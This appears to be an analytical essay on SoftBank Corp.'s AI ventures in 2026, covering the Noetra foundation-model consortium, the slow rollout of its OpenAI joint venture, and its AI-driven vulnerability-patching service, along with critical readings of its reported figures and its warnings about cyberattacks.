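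A government trial may test the models more fairly than the developers' own tests do. Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out a trial in which government staff use domestic models until March 2027. The agency plans to release a summary of the results in winter 2026 and to offer paid contracts for the best models from fiscal year 2027. The ministry's text also calls for comparing domestic and foreign models on capability, accuracy and safety, and for a system that can switch between them. SoftBank Corp. has already used Sarashina to help expand the database behind the agency's portal for businesses, according to SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026).

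Tamba also gave a commercial motive. He said Japanese phone companies once ran their own platforms for content and services, but lost that position to the foreign owners of smartphone operating systems and app stores. He called it a bitter experience that they must not repeat with AI. Miyakawa drew on the same history when he cited the iPhone as a precedent for selling OpenAI's technology. Both men have a point, since SoftBank Corp. did well selling iPhones while Apple kept the platform. If Crystal intelligence succeeds in the same way, OpenAI will be in Apple's position, and a homegrown model is SoftBank Corp.'s insurance against that.

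### Noetra

Keeping its own models as insurance is expensive, and since 2026 SoftBank Corp. has shared much of the cost. In April of that year it founded a company with NEC, Sony and Honda to develop a Japanese foundation model, which is eventually meant for "physical AI", the control of robots and other machines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported plans to hire about 100 engineers and appoint a senior SoftBank executive as president. The company is now called Noetra, and Tamba is its president.

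Noetra and AIST, a national research institute, won the contract for a project sponsored by the economy ministry, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). The government has committed up to 1 trillion yen over five years. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts the first year's share at 387.3 billion yen and says further funding depends on progress.

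Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* counts 44 investors in Noetra. They include Fujitsu and Hitachi, which also work with OpenAI, and SoftBank Corp.'s telecom competitors Rakuten and, through its research company, KDDI. Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model for Japanese text and AI agents, developed in stages from fiscal year 2026. It expects to follow with a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal year 2028, and aims for one that understands physical surroundings in fiscal year 2030.

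Noetra plans to build a computing system for this with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. In November 2025, SoftBank Corp. owned about 10,000 older AI chips. Construction should begin in April 2027 and the system should start operating in June 2028, so Noetra will have to train its first models on other Japanese providers' computers. If the schedule holds, it will have about ten months with the new system before fiscal year 2028 ends.

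In his statement for the launch, Miyakawa said that the data held by Japan's industries would be a key source of competitive strength and that using it securely within Japan was essential. He expected Noetra to play "a central role" in making that possible, and promised to support it with AI infrastructure and other resources.

At the August 2026 briefing, SoftBank Corp. said the government would own the system that houses the 27,500 chips. The company's own data centres would mainly provide its own services, and would be used chiefly for inference (running finished models) rather than training. It also said it would contribute as much as possible to Noetra's work, including by assigning people who had developed Sarashina.

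SB Intuitions has continued its own programme. In September 2026 it won state support for a model that controls two-armed factory robots (SB Intuitions, *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択*, 2026). It plans to train the model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data and to predict when a robot is about to fail, so that a person can step in remotely. In October it opened a free trial of six models to anyone with a Google account (林, *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*, 2026).

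Still, the most ambitious part of the work seems to be moving to Noetra. Tamba runs it, Sarashina's developers are to join it, and it will have far more computing power than SoftBank Corp. had for training. Its first planned model, for Japanese reasoning and agents, overlaps with what Sarashina already does. SB Intuitions would be left with smaller and more specialised models, perhaps trained using Noetra's as a teacher model.

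This is probably a better use of Japan's scarce engineers and chips than having several companies each train a large model that can't compete. But it is a retreat for SoftBank Corp., because Tamba promised in 2025 a proprietary technology that would help give the company advantages "no other company can match". Noetra intends to offer its models externally, so Fujitsu or KDDI may be able to sell services built on the same models.

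## Deployment to Japanese businesses, planned and actual

At the February 2025 briefing, SoftBank Corp. said it believed it could set up the joint venture within six months. It planned to start selling to large companies within fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2026, and to smaller firms and local governments later. About 1,000 people would join the venture, and SoftBank Corp. had already promised to automate more than 100 million of its own workflows. It did not set a price because it wanted to use the product itself first, measure the effects and base the price on the returns.

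### The timetable slips

The joint venture launched on 5 November 2025, nearly three months late and without a finished product. SoftBank Corp. was testing an early prototype and said it would offer the product to clients one company at a time, only after completing its own tests. It now aimed to have a sales organisation of about 1,000 people within a year, "depending on business growth". SoftBank announced at the launch that the partners planned to make the product available in 2026, which could still have meant before the fiscal year ended in March.

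SoftBank Corp. also forecast that the joint venture would not make a loss in its first fiscal year. This is limited evidence of demand, because if the venture uses SoftBank's fiscal year, its first year ended in March 2026, before it had anything to sell to outside clients. It could have avoided a loss by keeping its costs very low or by charging SoftBank companies for their own use.

SoftBank Corp. and the joint venture adopted OpenAI's Frontier platform on 6 February 2026. SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026) says that most companies still confine AI to individual employees or departments because it is hard to connect to existing data and systems and raises concerns about security and control.

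Suppose a customer asks a manufacturer to deliver an order two weeks early. An agent handling the request needs the stock level from the warehouse, the schedule from the factory and the customer's unpaid invoices from the finance department. Each is in a different system with its own access rules. Frontier is meant to let the manufacturer connect these systems, build agents that use them, and manage what the agents do. Someone at the manufacturer still has to decide whether a loyal customer with an overdue invoice should get the earlier date, and explain that decision to the engineers.

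SoftBank Corp. was already validating Frontier internally when it made the announcement, so the prototype it had tested in the autumn may well have been an early version of Frontier. The partners now aimed for a rollout "within 2026" and no longer mentioned fiscal year 2025, which had less than eight weeks left.

In May SoftBank Corp.'s finance team told investors that the company would launch its new AI businesses one after another from fiscal year 2026 and expected them to contribute fully to earnings only from fiscal year 2027. The company's plan for 1.7 trillion yen of operating income in fiscal year 2030 included Crystal intelligence, but "relatively conservatively". In February 2025 the company had expected the partnership to have an entirely positive effect on its results for fiscal year 2025.

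SoftBank Corp.'s "Cloud & AI" revenue rose 31% in the quarter to June 2026, according to SoftBank Corp. (2026), and 37% in the half year to September, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* (2026). This isn't good evidence that Crystal intelligence is selling, because SoftBank Corp. said in August that it expected Cloud & AI revenue to grow by about 174 billion yen between fiscal years 2025 and 2027, mostly from computing and data centres.

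### Results inside SoftBank Corp.

SoftBank Corp. was supposed to prove that the product works, as it had with the iPhone, but it has published mostly counts about its own use of OpenAI's products. At the launch in November 2025, the SoftBank companies reported that they had created about 2.5 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task. An employee can make one in a few minutes by writing some instructions, and may never open it again. The number still in use after a month would be more informative, and the number of hours they saved would be better still.

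OpenAI's Colin Jarvis predicted in February 2026 that the agent workflows at SoftBank Corp. "will scale revenue streams". The Sierra pilot produced measured results, but it used another company's agents. SoftBank Corp. doesn't appear to have published how many of the 100 million workflows it has automated, or what it has saved as a result. Clients need those figures because the company intended to base its price on the returns it measured.

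The best-documented use of OpenAI's technology inside SoftBank Corp. is in security. On 16 June 2026, at an event for about 200 people from 150 companies, Miyakawa described an internal test of the roughly 700 systems, out of about 1,800, whose source code SoftBank Corp. manages itself. According to SoftBank Corp. (2026), the test used OpenAI's technology and found 10,500 security vulnerabilities, about 4,000 of which were serious enough to need quick repair. That is an average of about 15 vulnerabilities per system tested.

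### Patching as a Service

The SoftBank companies launched Patching as a Service at the June event, offering clients the same kind of examination. A patch is a software change that repairs a weakness. SoftBank Corp. (2026) described the service in July as having four parts.

Suppose an online shop shows each order at a URL that ends in the order number. The page checks that the customer is logged in, but not that the order is hers, so she can change the number and read a stranger's address.

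1. **Source code assessment.** The AI reads the shop's code and notices the missing check. Where necessary, the service also tests whether anyone could exploit the weakness in a live system.
2. **Attack assessment.** The service simulates an attack from outside, using only what an attacker could observe. It might try a series of order numbers and see what comes back. This can reveal problems that are hard to see in the code.
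3. **Report and advice.** The shop receives a list of weaknesses with their likely effects, the order in which to fix them and recommended repairs. Specialists then advise on how to make the repairs in the shop's own systems.
4. **Patch deployment.** The service writes the missing check, tests it in a simulated copy of the system and installs it.

In its launch announcement of 16 June, SoftBank Corp. (2026) offered only assessments, planning and advice. The technology news site The Next Web, in *SoftBank and OpenAI launch "Patching as a Service"* (2026), pointed out that the service did not apply patches, despite its name, and was closer to an AI-assisted audit. By 14 July, SoftBank Corp. had added the fourth part, deployment, and announced the full launch.

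It also widened eligibility for the service to 3,000 companies, especially those that run critical infrastructure such as power and transport. SoftBank Corp. and the joint venture assigned about 1,000 people to deliver the service and advise clients. The company had planned a workforce of that size for Crystal intelligence as a whole in February 2025, and for the venture's sales organisation that November. The 1,000 people Miyakawa reported at work by August 2026 were working on security instead.

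### What the figures leave out

According to SoftBank, Miyakawa said at SoftBank World in July that 137 companies had requested assessments. The Next Web reported that everyone at the June event could apply for a free diagnosis. Since 150 companies attended, that offer could account for nearly all of the requests, so the total may not indicate strong demand. SoftBank Corp. hasn't said how many of the requests came from attendees.

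The assessments completed by then had found an average of about 280 potential vulnerabilities per 10 million lines of source code. SoftBank Corp. classified a quarter of them, about 70, as high-risk. That share may not be comparable with the 38% that it considered urgent in its own systems, because the two categories may have different definitions. The company also didn't say how many lines of its own code it had examined.

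Some of the potential weaknesses may not be real, because an AI reading source code may report a missing check that another part of the program performs. SoftBank Corp. didn't give a false-alarm rate for its clients, or say how many of the weaknesses an attacker could have used or how many the clients had since fixed. A service that reported every suspicious line would produce a higher count but be less useful, because the client's engineers would have to investigate each one.

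The clients' comments are better evidence of speed. A trading company said that its yearly assessment of one system usually took about two months, but that this time it had the source code report in two days. A healthcare-related company said that even the fastest services it had used needed two or three weeks. SoftBank Corp. chose the comments and didn't name the companies, and none of the comments describes a completed repair. A large time saving is still plausible, because AI is good at reading a lot of code quickly.

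In August SoftBank Corp. said it had begun providing the service to paying customers and applications were increasing, but it declined to disclose customers or terms. It doesn't appear to have named a customer since. On 25 November the joint venture added a service that tests whether an intruder can get into a client's systems from outside, according to TECH+'s *SB OAI Japan、OpenAI技術で「侵入できるか」を診断* (2026). It covers connections the client exposes to the internet, including the VPN equipment employees use to log in remotely. Clients get the results and proposed countermeasures within ten business days, and the joint venture has not published a price, according to GameBusiness.jp's *公開サイトやVPN装置に「外から入れるか」をAIで検証、OpenAIの技術でSB OAI Japanが診断サービス* (2026).

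### The second examination and the breach

At the earnings briefing on 9 November 2026, Miyakawa said that SoftBank Corp. had patched all 10,500 weaknesses in its own systems in about three months. When the company examined them again with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, it found about 35,000, according to 梅林's (2026) ITmedia report, *サイバー攻撃急増で「人の手では対応しきれない」*. Miyakawa said that nearly every new model finds more and that the company was, frankly, exhausted.

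The second count is more than three times the first. False alarms or faults introduced by the patches may account for some of the difference, but the most likely explanation is that the newer model is better at finding weaknesses. If so, the June figure depended as much on the model as on the systems, and a company that has repaired everything on its list is safe only from attackers whose tools are no better than the model that made the list. At the first round's pace of about 3,500 patches a month, repairing 35,000 weaknesses would take ten months. Miyakawa said that new models now arrive every week or so.

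This is good for sales, since clients have a reason to come back after every important new model. SoftBank Corp. has automated finding the weaknesses and applying the patches, but people still have to check that each system works properly afterwards. Miyakawa hopes to automate those checks by March 2027. They may be the hardest part to automate, because a program can run without errors and still calculate a discount wrongly, and it may take someone who knows the business to notice.

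He also apologised for a breach at IDC Frontier, a SoftBank Corp. subsidiary. On 7 October, attackers had entered its cloud service and stopped or encrypted some of the servers used by 495 companies and local governments. They exploited a weakness in open-source software used by the system that checks users' identities. SoftBank Corp. had assessed and patched the applications it developed itself, but had not assessed this software.

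Nobody had used OpenAI's technology to check the software involved in the breach, so the breach doesn't show that the technology missed the weakness. Even a large number of repairs guarantees little when the examination covers only part of what a company runs. Most companies depend heavily on software they didn't write, so clients should ask what an assessment leaves out. SoftBank Corp. has since extended its own checks to open-source software and beyond the original 1,800 systems.

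### A first product or a substitute

In August, SoftBank Corp. was asked how Patching as a Service differed from Crystal intelligence. It called the service an important area "toward realizing" Crystal intelligence, and said it wanted to offer various services under that name and was giving this one priority.

Security is a good place to start because companies need it urgently, while few urgently need a better monthly report. The work is also easier to check. After repairing the online shop's page, an engineer can try the stranger's order number again and see whether the page blocks it. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has given a customer the right delivery date. Similar mistakes also turn up in the code of banks, shops and railways, so SoftBank Corp. can reuse more of what it learns than it could with agents built around each client's habits.

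The service also resembles the agents that Altman described in February 2025. It works through several steps, uses the client's source code and, since July, can change the client's systems. A company that has given SoftBank Corp.'s engineers this access may be more willing to let them connect an agent to its accounts.

But the partners had promised an AI that would work across a company's departments and transform its management. Patching as a Service makes a company's software safer but doesn't change the rest of its work, such as the monthly report that the finance department still prepares by hand. If SoftBank Corp. can describe any service built on OpenAI's models as a step towards Crystal intelligence, it can claim progress indefinitely without delivering the general agents.

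Starting with security was probably the right decision and an unusually quick response to a growing threat, but the security offering is not the original product. The best evidence that it is a first step toward that product would be an outside company using the joint venture's agents for ordinary work in several departments. SoftBank Corp. had planned to begin that rollout by the end of 2026, but the joint venture's new offering in late November was another security test.

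### Miyakawa's warnings about cyberattacks

Miyakawa bases his argument for the service on a broader warning about "cyber models", which he described at SoftBank World. Developers of these AI models relax some of the usual restrictions, under controlled conditions, so that the models can do advanced security work. Such a model can combine several weaknesses, such as an outdated program, a wrong setting and a weak login, into a route through a company's systems. Miyakawa warned that once such models are openly available to use and modify, people without specialist skills will be able to launch highly sophisticated attacks.

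By November he thought something similar was happening. He said that attacks had risen sharply as new open models came out from about July, and he mentioned Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 SoftBank Corp. had recorded about 300 million attempts a month to find a way into its systems. The number had recently reached 600 to 700 million, after growing by about 100 million a month since August. Staff used to investigate suspicious traffic and hold a meeting before acting, but the company now cuts it off first and investigates afterwards.

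AI could reasonably explain at least part of this large increase. But the timing alone doesn't show which tools the attackers used, and simple programs could already probe systems in huge numbers before these models existed. Miyakawa also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open models, since his company sells protection based on OpenAI's closed ones. The danger is still real, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model when an attacker is using it.

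He compared patching to a vaccine and wants companies to go well beyond it, by reviewing all their systems and replacing their source code with code suited to the latest AI. The old systems contain mistakes that people overlook and AI can exploit, he argued, because human teams and several suppliers built them together. He compared the task to rebuilding Chicago from the ground up after the fire of 1871. SoftBank Corp. plans to sell this work too, as a modernisation service that reorganises code, translates it into newer programming languages and moves old systems to the cloud.

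The 35,000 weaknesses found after a complete round of patching support his view that repairs alone won't be enough, but they don't show that rebuilding would be. New code also has mistakes, and each new model would search it just as thoroughly. Chicago could build on cleared ground, while a bank has to keep its old system running until the new one is ready. Many companies would do better to rebuild only their oldest and most exposed systems and repair the rest.

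In his statements about the OpenAI partnership, Miyakawa has discussed the risks of cyberattacks and of connecting AI directly to a company's systems. At SoftBank World he said that AI has "a dark side in the form of cyberattacks". In his published remarks at these briefings and events, he does not discuss job losses or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable AI. Most of the audience were investors, reporters and customers with other questions, so the omission does not show what he thinks about either issue.
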